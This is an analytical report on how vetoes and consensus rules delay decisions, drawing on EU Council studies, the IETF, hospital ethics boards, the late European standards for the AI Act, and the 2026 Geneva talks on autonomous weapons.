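Golub's results for the European Parliament help to separate the effect of a veto from that of extra procedure. The cooperation procedure of 1987 let Parliament propose amendments at a second reading, but a unanimous Council could override it. This procedure lengthened decisions by 147 per cent. The co-decision procedure, which the Maastricht Treaty introduced, gave Parliament an absolute veto and lengthened decisions by 174 per cent. Most of the delay therefore appeared before Parliament had an absolute veto, but the estimates are too imprecise to show how much the veto itself added.

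In the simplest version of the theory, each additional member with a veto makes the body slower. Golub found no such effect when Greece joined the European Community in 1981 or when Spain and Portugal joined in 1986. The new members' views may have fallen between those of existing members, which would make their vetoes redundant in Tsebelis's model. Golub suggests that the new members' views were already fairly close to those of the others because countries had to accept existing European law before joining.

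### Why the Council studies disagree

For the years both studies cover, they differ greatly on how much unanimity slowed the Council. One reason may be that they studied different laws. Golub chose directives because he considered them more important and contentious than the many routine regulations on farm prices and customs duties. Schulz and König object that directives make up less than a fifth of EU legislation and that Golub did not account for policy areas.

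König (2008), in *Analysing the Process of EU Legislative Decision-Making*, used the Council's agendas to check whether directives were more contentious than regulations. Ministers approve "A items" without debate and discuss "B items". Between 1987 and 1993, 27 per cent of directives were B items, compared with 16 per cent of regulations. Between 1995 and 1999, 10 per cent of directives were B items, compared with 17 per cent of regulations. Directives are therefore a poor proxy for controversial laws in general, though they may have been more controversial in some of the relevant years.

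Unfinished proposals are another problem, because dropping them would remove the slowest cases and make the Council look too fast. Both studies use event history analysis, which counts a pending proposal as having taken at least as long as it has so far. But Schulz and König note that some proposals pending for years may have been rejected, since the Council can reject a proposal by not acting on it. Golub's figures appear to leave out 121 proposals that the Commission withdrew. If unanimity made the Commission give up on hopeless proposals more often, leaving them out would make unanimity look faster than it was.

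Golub also criticised an earlier version of Schulz and König's work for ignoring changes in the voting rule. A proposal might begin under unanimity in 1985 and switch to majority voting in 1987 while still pending. He dealt with this by ending the measurement period at each treaty change and counting proposals still pending then as undecided.

The dispute then moved to the choice of statistical model. The log-logistic model that all three used at first lets the chance of a decision rise and then fall. Golub later preferred the Cox model, which doesn't require the chance to follow a particular shape over time. In its basic form, however, the Cox model assumes that majority voting multiplies the chance of a decision by the same amount at every stage. That assumption fails here, as the pattern around 300 days suggests. Golub added terms that let the effect vary with time, and König replied that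 Golub had given no good reason for their particular form.

The choice affected some results but not others. In *Survival Analysis and European Union Decision-making*, Golub (2007) still found that majority voting sped up decisions and that Parliament's powers slowed them down, but enlargement now appeared to speed them up. König reports that a further analysis by Golub and Bernard Steunenberg reversed the Thatcher effect, so that her time in office was associated with faster decisions. A variable that marks only Thatcher's years in power can't separate her influence from other changes at the same time, such as German unification, which happened in 1990, the year she left office.

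A better test needs a measure of what governments wanted. König (2007) estimated the positions of all member states in several policy areas and applied them to almost 9,500 proposals made between 1984 and 1999. In most areas, decisions took longer when governments' positions were further apart, and majority voting still sped decisions up. According to these estimates, Britain under Thatcher rarely held an extreme position on agriculture or trade, though it did on the internal market.

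The Council evidence therefore gives good support for the direction of the effect and little for its size. Every study in König's comparison found that majority voting was faster, but estimates of the difference range from small to almost fivefold. The studies also cover only the period before the large enlargement of 2004, when the Council had at most fifteen members.

### Commercial stakes at the IETF

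A body can slow down without any change in its decision rule. Simcoe (2012), in *Standard Setting Committees*, studied the IETF, where nobody has a formal veto. The IETF became slower at producing standards between 1993 and 2003, as the internet changed from a research network into a commercial one. Simcoe modelled a standards committee, tested the model on IETF data, and linked the slowdown to conflicts over who would gain from each standard.

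This kind of disagreement differs from the distance between members in Tsebelis's theory. Two companies may want equally strict and good standards, and still fight over whose design to adopt because the winner's products already use it. Commercialisation also brought more users and more complicated technology, which could slow engineers down even if they had no money at stake. It is therefore less certain that commercial conflict caused the slowdown than that the slowdown happened.

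### Consensus as a war of attrition

Farrell and Simcoe (2012), in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, model such a fight as a war of attrition, in which each side holds out hoping the other will give up first. The members cannot pay each other or combine their proposals, so one side has to concede. Delay hurts everyone, but it can also reveal which proposal is better.

Suppose companies A and B each sponsor a procedure for testing AI models, and the committee must choose one. The mechanism works as follows.

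1. Each company knows the quality of its own procedure but not its rival's.
2. A company gains more if the committee adopts its own procedure, and gains more still if that procedure is good.
3. At each moment, each company weighs the chance that its rival is about to concede against the cost of waiting longer.
4. The company with the worse procedure has less to gain from winning. It also has reason to think that a rival that is still holding out has a good one. It therefore concedes first, and the better procedure wins.

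A numerical version shows when the wait is worthwhile. Let each procedure's quality *q* be equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The loser receives a benefit equal to the winning procedure's quality, and the winner receives 1 + *v* times that quality, so *v* measures the company's vested interest. The value of having a standard falls continuously at a rate *r* per month. If both companies act in their own interest, each will concede after

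*t*(*q*) = −(*v*/*r*) ln(1 − *q*²) months.

With *v* = 1 and *r* = 0.05, a company whose procedure has a quality of 0.5 gives up after about six months, and one with a quality of 0.8 gives up after about twenty months. Doubling the vested interest doubles how long each company holds out.

In this example, the war of attrition always selects the better procedure, which has an average quality of 0.67, compared with 0.50 if the chair tosses a coin at the start. But part of that value is lost because of the delay.

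| Method | Average value if the winner gets twice the quality (*v* = 1) | Average value if the winner gets three times the quality (*v* = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin at once | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Wait until one company concedes | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Wait, then toss a coin if neither has conceded | 0.57 | 0.55 |

The delay is worth it when vested interests are moderate, but when they are large, the committee would do better to choose at random on the first day. Under the last method, a neutral chair tosses a coin if neither company has conceded after about ten weeks when vested interests are moderate, or seven when they are large. This method does best because companies with poor procedures still concede before the deadline, while two companies with good procedures don't spend a year or more fighting over a small difference. These numbers are only illustrative, but Farrell and Simcoe also conclude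 more generally that either random choice or the war of attrition can be better, and that a neutral person who breaks deadlocks can improve on both, even without knowing which proposal is superior.

They also find that reducing vested interests can encourage companies to improve their proposals, because shorter delays let a good proposal keep more of its value. This is surprising, since a company that gains less from winning might be expected to put in less effort. *Choosing the Rules for Formal Standardization* (Farrell, 1996), which makes an earlier version of the argument, suggests changing patent policies and voting rules, and starting work on standards early. An early start probably helps because companies have not yet invested in rival designs.

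Companies can also stop waiting for the committee and make their products work together in other ways. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) describes options such as following a leading company or using converters. These put some limit on how long a fight over compatibility can last. They are less useful for a safety rule, since a company that doesn't want the rule may be content to have none.

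The same point weakens the claim that delay favours the better proposal. In the model, both sides lose by waiting. But if company A likes the existing lax rule, it loses nothing by waiting and can outlast E, the consumer organisation, even if E's proposal is much better. A wealthy participant may also outlast a poor one. The model suits a choice between two technical designs better than a dispute over how many weeks of testing to require, where members can settle on a number in between.

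### Ethics boards at many hospitals

Separate approvals can cause delay even when the reviewers never bargain with each other. In the United States, a medical study run at many hospitals used to need approval from each hospital's ethics board. Each board could veto the study only at its own hospital, but researchers who needed every site had to wait for the slowest board.

The times varied widely even when the boards were reviewing the same research. *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations* reports on two studies that went to 35 boards after the coordinating centres' own boards had approved them. The median time to a final decision was 38.5 days, and times ranged from 0 to 139 days. A study that could not start without every hospital would have to wait for the slowest board.

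Adding boards lengthens the wait even if every board is fairly quick. Suppose each board has a 95 per cent chance of deciding within 100 days, independently of the others. The chance that all of them decide within 100 days falls to 60 per cent with ten boards and 17 per cent with 35. *IRB challenges in multisite studies*, a case report and commentary, reports that multiple reviews delayed one national study by six to eight months, by the study's own estimate.

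Much of the delay can also come before any board sees the application. Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013), in *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, followed a quality-improvement study at 14 sites, where 13 of the boards reviewed it independently. The local researchers took 45 days to apply, and the boards then took 14 days on average to approve the study. Most boards used a shortened procedure, so riskier research might have taken longer.

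In a group of genetic studies described in *Ethical Considerations Related to Return of Results from Genomic Medicine Projects*, approval took between 11 and 90 working days, with a median of 32. Preparing the applications had taken 100 days on average. The site with the fastest approval had spent several years discussing the plans beforehand, including with the board's leaders. Measuring only from when the application arrived would therefore make that site look much faster than it was. The Council studies may also miss earlier discussions, since they measure time only from when the Commission publishes a proposal.

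Since January 2020, US federal rules have required most federally funded studies at several American sites to use a single review board. That should remove the wait for the slowest of many boards, but it doesn't speed up slow applications, and a busy central board could become a bottleneck. *A multisite study of performance drivers among institutional review boards* (Caligiuri, Allen and colleagues, 2017) examined 807 clinical trials at five Californian campuses and identified high workload as one influence on approval times.

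None of these studies compares similar research before and after the change, so they don't show whether the single-board rule has saved time. They do suggest that any saving will be largest for studies with many sites and smallest where local preparation takes most of the time.

A committee can also become faster without losing its power to refuse. *Systems approach to assessing and improving local human research Institutional Review Board performance* describes a committee that took a median of 53 days to approve one type of trial, significantly longer than other committees at the same institution. It was repeating a scientific review that the US Food and Drug Administration had already done, although the committee could not change the trial plans. After its chair received training and data on the committee's performance, its approval times matched those of the other committees.

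### Causes of delay in AI bodies

The number of vetoes, the distance between members' positions and the commercial stakes can each slow an AI body down, and fixing one may not fix the others. Suppose the committee of five has spent a year on its testing rule. If A wants two weeks and E wants nine, requiring three votes instead of five would probably help. If A and B agree on the number of weeks but each wants the committee to adopt its own testing software, removing E's veto would achieve nothing. A deadline with a neutral tie-breaker would be more useful, as would a requirement that the winner license its software to everyone on equal terms.

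If the committee has already agreed and is waiting for five organisations to finish separate legal reviews, the delay comes from the number of approvals. Running the reviews at the same time, or accepting one review on behalf of all five, could save months without changing anyone's vote on the substance.

A small body is therefore not necessarily fast. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would begin with three companies. They may want similar safety rules, but they compete directly for customers, and the rules would affect their products differently. Its delays might resemble those of the IETF more than those of the EU Council. The European standards for the AI Act are late even though no country has a veto over them.

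The Council's fourfold or fivefold differences are a poor guide to how much time an AI committee would save by giving up unanimity. Ministers can exchange concessions across farming, trade and taxation, whereas a technical committee has much less to offer a reluctant member. The committee could therefore spend less time bargaining, because members soon see that no deal is possible, or stay deadlocked much longer, because nobody can offer the last holdout enough to agree.

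## Europe's AI Act standards and the shortened procedure of October 2025

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up their overdue standards for the EU's AI Act by removing some of the points at which members could hold up a draft. Disagreement was only one of several causes of the delay, so the case helps show how much time a body can save by relaxing its consensus procedure.

### From the first request to the missed deadlines

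CEN and CENELEC set up their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. In May 2023, while the AI Act was still a proposal, the European Commission asked them to deliver standards by April 2025 for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit assessment and law enforcement. The Act's final text appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024, which left the committee about nine months to adapt its drafts to it.

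In September 2024 CEN and CENELEC told the Commission that work on the standards was significantly delayed. The Commission then replaced its request with the *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). It covers ten subjects: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment (checking that a system meets the requirements). The new deadline was 31 August 2025, less than ten weeks after the decision.

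CEN and CENELEC missed that date too, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) confirms. None of the requested drafts had reached the public enquiry stage.

### Causes of the delay

JTC 21's secretariat explained the delay to EU governments in September 2025, in slides circulated as the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). It said that the standards were technically complex and the first of their kind, that many of the experts were new to writing standards, and that building consensus among them took time. The European Files adds that there is still no scientific consensus on some topics, such as trustworthiness.

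The voting thresholds at CEN and CENELEC can't have caused the missed deadlines, because countries had not yet held an enquiry vote on any of these drafts. If the decision rule slowed the work, it did so in the working groups, where experts try to agree on a text before it goes to the countries.

One working group handled both risk management and quality management. It agreed unanimously on its quality-management draft on 14 October 2025, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce. In December, the group was still working through more than 400 "reconsideration requests" on risk management, according to the newsletter's next edition. Reaching consensus therefore doesn't always take so long. Risk management may have been technically harder, or the experts may have disagreed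 about it more. If they did, the consensus procedure probably added to the delay, since a simple majority could have dismissed some of the requests sooner.

In 2024 the committee also declined to develop two key standards jointly with ISO and IEC, ETUC reported. The Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001, an existing standard on how organisations should manage AI, and found it unsuitable for the Act's quality-management rules because its concept of risk and overall objective differed from the Act's. Writing a new standard took longer, but a lower voting threshold would not have made ISO/IEC 42001 fit the law.

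| Cause of delay | Evidence | Would a lower threshold have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Late legal text | Final AI Act published nine months before the first deadline | No |
| Too few technical experts | The Commission's main explanation in November 2025; the group on datasets was still asking for contributions in December | No |
| Inexperienced participants | The secretariat's account | Very little |
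| Drafts that did not fit the law | Problems that the Commission found in its reviews | No |
| Disagreement among experts | More than 400 requests on risk management | Probably |

Nobody has published an estimate of how many months each cause of the delay added, but most of the known causes would have slowed the committee under any voting rule.

### What the October 2025 measures changed

The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC supervise all their committees. On 30 September 2025 they put off new JTC 21 projects that had no direct link to the Commission's request. At a joint meeting on 14–16 October they took further steps aimed at making the standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026.

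The boards asked JTC 21 to form a small drafting group of experts already active in the committee. This group would finish six of the most delayed drafts and send them to the working groups "for information and final comments". The boards also allowed CEN and CENELEC to publish a standard directly after a positive enquiry vote, without the separate formal vote on the final text.

The ordinary rules already let a committee skip the formal vote if it accepts no technical changes after the enquiry. Under the October 2025 procedure, if a draft skips the formal vote, JTC 21 will instead deal with any comments in the next version of the standard, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. A draft with a fault that everybody recognises could therefore become a European standard if enough countries had voted for it.

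| Stage | Usual opportunity to block or delay | Under the October measures |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Experts in the working group can keep objecting | For six drafts, a small group finishes the text and the others comment on it |
| Enquiry vote | A large enough minority of countries can defeat the draft | No change |
| Comments from the enquiry | The committee must decide on each one before publication | They can wait for the next version |
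| Formal vote | Countries can reject the final text | Not needed after a positive enquiry vote |
| Legal effect | The Commission can refuse to recognise the standard | No change |

Suppose a country supports a draft on human oversight but considers one clause too weak. Normally it can vote yes at the enquiry and ask for a stronger clause. If the committee revises the draft but doesn't strengthen that clause, the country can still vote no on the final text. If there is only one vote, the country must either accept the weak clause for now or oppose the whole draft. Some might oppose it, so a draft that would have passed after revision could fail under the shorter procedure.

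The measures also made a draft more of a take-it-or-leave-it offer. This gave its drafters the power that Romer and Rosenthal describe, which grows as the consequences of rejecting the offer get worse. In October 2025 companies expected to face the Act's high-risk duties from August 2026, possibly with no harmonised standards to follow. Countries that wanted to spare companies this had a reason to accept a text they would otherwise have sent back.

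The boards called the measures exceptional and temporary. They argued that working groups would still see every draft, that the enquiry would remain open to all national members and stakeholders, and that they had consulted the organisations representing small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers in European standardisation.

According to ETUC, some experts in the working groups raised concerns about the decisions, and JTC 21's chair prepared an implementation plan to take account of them. The measures arguably undermine consensus, because a working group that receives a finished text for information hasn't agreed to it, and a later vote among countries can't replace the missing discussion. If the next version of a standard takes years, companies can rely on a weak clause in the meantime.

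The boards are right that countries could still defeat a draft at the enquiry after the October measures. But participants without a vote, such as consumer groups and trade unions, lost the most influence, because they depend on the working groups, where a persistent objection can hold up a text, and on the committee's duty to deal with their comments before publication.

JTC 21 seems to have applied the measures fairly cautiously. In December 2025 it was launching internal ballots on two drafts before sending them to enquiry. Its new calendar still included meetings to resolve comments, though with strict time limits.

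### Results up to December 2026

The enquiry on the draft quality management standard, prEN 18286, closed on 22 January 2026. CEN and CENELEC later published the standard as EN 18286:2026, and the Commission announced on 19 October that it had published the reference in the Official Journal, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada para la gestión de*. EN 18286 was the first harmonised standard for the AI Act, as the law firm Arthur Cox notes in its *Horizon Scanner* (2026).

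The standard is weak evidence that the October measures worked. The working group had agreed on the text by the first day of the boards' meeting, so the agreement cannot be due to the small drafting group. The standard must have passed at least one weighted vote among countries, but it is unclear whether CEN and CENELEC skipped the second, an eight-week formal vote. Almost nine months passed between the end of the enquiry and the Commission's announcement, which left plenty of time to hold it.

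The other drafts fell behind the calendar that JTC 21 presented in November 2025.

| Draft | Plan in late 2025 | Later progress |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | Enquiry closes 22 January 2026 | Published; legal effect from October 2026 |
| Logging | Enquiry opens 23 January 2026 | Enquiry draft dated May 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness | Enquiry opens 11 February 2026 | Still unpublished in October 2026 |
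| Conformity assessment | Enquiry opens by February 2026 | Still unpublished in October 2026 |
| Risk management | Draft complete by mid-December 2025 | Enquiry draft dated May 2026; German enquiry from September to November |
| Cybersecurity | New draft before Christmas 2025 | Still unpublished in October 2026 |

The enquiry drafts on logging and risk management are CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and *AI Risk Management* (2026). Germany's standards body, DIN, held its public enquiry on risk management from 11 September to 11 November (DIN, *AI Risk Management*, 2026). That left seven weeks in the year. A formal vote takes eight, so CEN and CENELEC could publish this standard in 2026 only by skipping the vote.

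On 21 October, European Parliament Research reported that one standard had been published and the rest were still in development. CEN and CENELEC had therefore met the fourth-quarter target for quality management, but at that pace they were very unlikely to meet it for all the standards.

The drafts still slipped by several months even though the boards had removed opportunities to object, which fits the view that disagreement was not the main problem. The delay might have been even longer without the October measures, and there is no similar committee to compare them with. The Commission had also added its own check, confirming in November 2025 that it would assess every requested draft before the public enquiry. Some of the time saved at the end of the process may therefore have gone into extra work at the beginning.

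There is little evidence on whether the standards became stricter or laxer. The working group put aside contributions on a catalogue of AI risks to finish the risk-management draft sooner, and planned to take them up as a separate project in 2026. It had probably put them aside before October 2025. The draft on logging was called "Logging, transparency and human oversight" in late 2025 and only "Logging" by May 2026. The committee may have moved the other two subjects to separate drafts, so the shorter title doesn't show that it weakened them.

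The quality-management standard is meant to cover all the Act's requirements on that subject, whereas ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard that the Commission turned down, covers only some. The Commission's refusal explains the wider scope better than the October measures do.

### Postponement of the high-risk duties

The late standards also affected the law. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to link the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards and other support. Anyone able to delay a standard would then have had some influence over when those duties began. A company that disliked the duties would have had a new reason to keep its experts objecting in JTC 21.

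The Council and Parliament moved the duties to fixed dates, which removed that incentive. Their amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the duties were due to begin. According to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*, the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. AI built into products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices and toys, has until 2 August 2028. The text from the Council of the EU lists the late standards among the reasons for the change.

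JTC 21 had no formal power over the AI Act, yet its delay helped to postpone part of the Act by sixteen months. There is no evidence that any member stalled in order to postpone it. But the delay benefited companies that wanted to avoid the Act's duties for as long as possible, while people whom an unsafe recruitment or credit system might harm had to wait longer for protection. Farrell and Simcoe's model of consensus does not include delay that benefits some parties and harms others in this way.

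The new dates also weaken the boards' argument for the October measures. In 2025, skipping a vote might have given companies a standard before their duties began. The first duties now begin in December 2027, so CEN and CENELEC have time to answer the enquiry comments and hold formal votes on most of the remaining drafts, if drafting is not delayed much further.

### The Commission's power to refuse a standard

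A European standard gives companies the presumption of compliance only after the Commission has assessed it and published its reference in the Official Journal. The Commission therefore effectively has a veto, although it has no vote in JTC 21. Seven of its officials observe the committee and explain what the law requires, but they don't draft the standards.

The European Commission described how it uses this power in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the AI drafts. They used a checklist to assess, for example, whether each requirement was clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and whether others could repeat the tests and get the same result. They found problems with the drafts' level of detail, structure and scope, and with how the standards fitted together.

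Later in 2025 the Commission reviewed the draft on cybersecurity and listed the improvements needed for it to become a harmonised standard. The drafting team then began a comprehensive rewrite because the Commission might otherwise have refused the finished standard.

Unlike a company's veto, the Commission's veto works against lax standards. The Commission can refuse a standard that falls short of the Act, but it says it may not interfere with the technical content of one that meets the legal conditions. Its veto therefore sets a minimum level of stringency but can't force the committee to go beyond the Act. How well the veto protects people depends on how well the Commission applies it.

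Article 41 of the AI Act also allows the Commission to issue its own "common specifications" if CEN and CENELEC fail to deliver adequate standards. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning any at that stage, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Countries that block a standard, or experts who insist on a weak one, therefore risk losing control of the text to the Commission.

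Parliament and the member states can object to a standard after the Commission has recognised it. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw its recognition, so an objection is not a veto.

### Industry's weight and the Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated JTC 21. The Commission cited a survey in reply, which JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness had launched in March 2025. According to the survey, more than half of the committee's experts came from civil society, public authorities or universities, or described themselves as independent.

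The survey is inconclusive, partly because an independent expert may be a consultant with corporate clients. The complaint included a request that consultants disclose whom they represent. A head count also doesn't measure how much time each expert can give, and paid company staff can often give more. This difference mattered more after the October measures, because the boards wanted the small drafting group to be made up of people who were already active.

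Other interest groups hold some influential positions. Small Business Standards, an association for smaller companies, leads the working group on risk and quality management. ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU gives ANEC about €1.37 million a year and ETUC about €366,000 for work on standards of every kind, not just AI. The environmental organisation ECOS mostly follows the AI work without joining the technical discussions.

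The Commission considers it reasonable for industry to play a central part, because companies have the technical knowledge and will be the main users of the standards. It rejected applying its expert groups' conflict-of-interest rules, since these would exclude the companies that supply AI systems.

No single company can vote down a European standard, but a company's employees could still slow a draft in a working group or persuade several national standards bodies to vote against it. Outsiders can't check whether this happens, because the public has no access to JTC 21's agendas, minutes or membership list. Even the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, not their employer.

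The Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in access to finished harmonised standards. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pointed out in April 2026 in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that the Court did not decide whether the same applies to papers from the drafting stage. The Commission maintains that drafts are not yet part of EU law and that releasing preparatory papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

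On 27 November 2026 Anjinho asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her requests do not bind the Commission, which regards the procedures of CEN and CENELEC as the internal affairs of private organisations. The Commission's current request for AI standards expires on 28 February 2027. If it issues another, it could try to require CEN and CENELEC to publish minutes and name experts' employers. But they can decline a request, so the Commission would need their agreement.

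## Whether vetoes make rules weaker or stricter

The European Commission uses its veto over AI standards to keep out lax ones. Researchers who study treaties, however, usually expect vetoes to weaken rules, because a state that dislikes a rule can withhold its consent until the others accept a weaker one. The political scientist Arild Underdal gave the classic statement of this argument in a 1980 book about fisheries in the north-east Atlantic. He wrote that where all significant parties must agree and they consider a rule only on its own merits, "collective action will be limited to those measures acceptable to ...", and he called this the law of the least ambitious programme.

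### Exceptions to Underdal's law

Underdal assumed that a rule needs the consent of every state it will bind, that governments judge proposals by their likely consequences, and that each cares only about its own gains. He accepted that arguments, payments or pressure could get a reluctant state to consent. In 1998 he added that a state has a veto in practice only if the others need its participation. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, for example, came into force even though the United States had rejected it.

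Hovi and Sprinz, in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, argued in 2006 that the law applies less widely than people often claim. Many international bodies can decide by majority. In the late 1980s, talks on catalytic converters for European cars stalled over small cars while unanimity applied. Governments agreed on an ambitious rule after majority voting replaced unanimity, although other factors helped. Governments often avoid voting even when the rules allow it. In a database of environmental agreements that Hovi and Sprinz cite, the formal rule was unanimity or consensus in 47 per cent of cases, but governments used one or the other in 79 per cent.

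The effect of a veto also depends on what happens when no agreement is reached. Underdal assumed that each state would then do as it liked. But once a common rule exists, a veto can block its repeal. Any permanent member of the UN Security Council could have vetoed the sanctions on Iraq in 1990. Lifting them later required nine votes and no veto, so any permanent member could also keep them in place.

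A proposal may also be weaker than the default. In 1996–97 Britain proposed limiting the powers of the European Court of Justice, which would have made European law harder to enforce. Treaty changes needed unanimity, and the proposals failed.

The order of votes can also decide the result. Suppose states X and Y both prefer either of two reforms to the default, but X favours the strict one and Y the mild one. If they vote on the strict reform first, Y can veto it, knowing that X will then accept the mild one rather than keep the default. If they vote on the mild reform first, X can veto it and get the strict one for the same reason. The reform voted on last has the advantage, provided that nobody can bring back a rejected proposal.

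### The Geneva weapons conference

In November 2026, none of these exceptions helped the states that wanted strict rules on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to decide whether to start negotiating rules on these weapons. Any of the convention's 128 parties could block a decision, and the convention had no specific rule on autonomous weapons that a strict state could defend with a veto.

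Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations beforehand, according to the Associated Press report *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) explains that campaigners wanted a binding protocol within a year. The United States had suggested in October that negotiations take five years.

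On the first morning, Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, take part in the debate, which prevented the conference from adopting an agenda. Six hours later the conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, was still looking for a solution, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. Similar disputes had disrupted earlier meetings, with states blocking observers or refusing to confirm the rules of procedure, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. In 2026 the objections forced the conference to cancel several formal meetings and delegates negotiated informally instead, The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports.

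*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text then changed. Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty.

| Time | Text under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, but with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
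| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly set out existing law |
| Friday night | A protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2.00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3.30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions" in the two o'clock text. Its head of delegation reportedly said the delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.

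The majority gave way so often partly because the mandate of the convention's expert group on autonomous weapons was about to end. If the conference had agreed on nothing, the treaty's supporters might have lost the group in which they had worked for years. Russia probably cared less about keeping the group, so it had less to lose by waiting.

### The United States and other reluctant states

Campaigners blame the United States as well as Russia. Løvold writes that both countries gradually weakened the text and got what they wanted, but he attributes the last objections, made in the early hours of Saturday, to Russia alone. Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had obstructed the talks deliberately and in bad faith, while the Americans had looked for a text everyone could accept, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian account of the newspaper's report.

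Exame's *Conferência da ONU sobre 'robôs assassinos' chega à reta final sem consenso* (2026) reports that a diplomat also said on the Friday that only one delegation still actively opposed opening negotiations. The diplomat did not name it, but Russia is by far the most likely. The United States therefore seems to have resisted a binding treaty, but not the word "negotiate". If so, the final mandate fits Underdal's law, because the least willing state determined its strength. Without Russia's veto, the mandate would probably have been stronger, but only as strong as the United States would accept.

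Other governments had doubts too. The Guardian's report lists South Korea, Japan, Türkiye, Britain, France and Germany as preferring a non-binding agreement, but also says that European and NATO countries supported a new protocol or were open to one. France was promoting a mix of binding and non-binding provisions, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. In September Türkiye had told the expert group that its work should not become a step towards a binding instrument, according to a United Nations transcript. Russia's open refusal may have spared some of these governments from having to object themselves.

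Estimates of the majority's size differ because they count different things. The Guardian put the number of states demanding new law at more than 100, and The News International at nearly 100. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counted 130 supporters of a binding instrument by August, including states outside the convention. In the General Assembly's October vote, 163 states called for negotiations, five opposed them and nine abstained. But only 66 of the convention's 128 parties, just over half, had said by August that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's draft. A simple-majority rule could have allowed negotiations to start, but under a two-thirds rule the result might have been closer than the October vote suggests.

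### Progress or delay

Thöni and Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, both called the outcome a "significant achievement". Nakamitsu said that the path to a binding treaty was still open, though she also spoke of a glass half full or half empty. Their case looks reasonable compared with the expert group's earlier mandates. In 2021 its task was to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", as Stop Killer Robots reported at the time. From 2023 it was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", according to a United Nations (2025) document. The group must now produce an instrument within two years.

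All three mandates require consensus, however, so Russia can object again when the group drafts the text. Thöni said the parties will decide at the end whether the text is binding, non-binding or a mixture, according to Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı*. That decision gives any state another chance to block a treaty. Human Rights Watch (2021) held Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for preventing negotiations at the previous review conference in 2021. Five years later, the majority had gained a more definite task for the expert group, but still no commitment to binding rules.

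The procedural dispute also kept the conference from reviewing how states were applying the convention's existing rules, a task unrelated to autonomous weapons. Nakamitsu called the missed review especially unfortunate at a time of growing conflict and civilian deaths.

Stop Killer Robots had suggested getting round the veto through Article 8 of the convention, which it reads as letting a majority of the parties, at least 65, call a conference to negotiate a new protocol. All states could attend, including those outside the convention. But Article 8 also requires such a conference to adopt protocols in the same way as the convention, which governments adopted by consensus in 1980. A majority could therefore probably call the conference but not adopt a protocol over another state's objection.

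### Landmines and cluster munitions

Governments have twice avoided this problem by leaving the convention's talks and writing a treaty elsewhere. In 1996 the parties tightened the convention's rules on landmines but did not agree to ban them. Canada then invited governments that wanted a ban on anti-personnel mines to negotiate one separately. They finished the text in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, and withdrew when the others refused.

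Cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, followed a similar course. The convention's 2006 review conference did not agree to negotiate a ban, so Norway started separate talks. In May 2008, 107 states adopted a treaty in Dublin. Both treaties ban the weapons they cover, with narrow exceptions, instead of regulating their use. None of the United States, Russia and China has joined either treaty.

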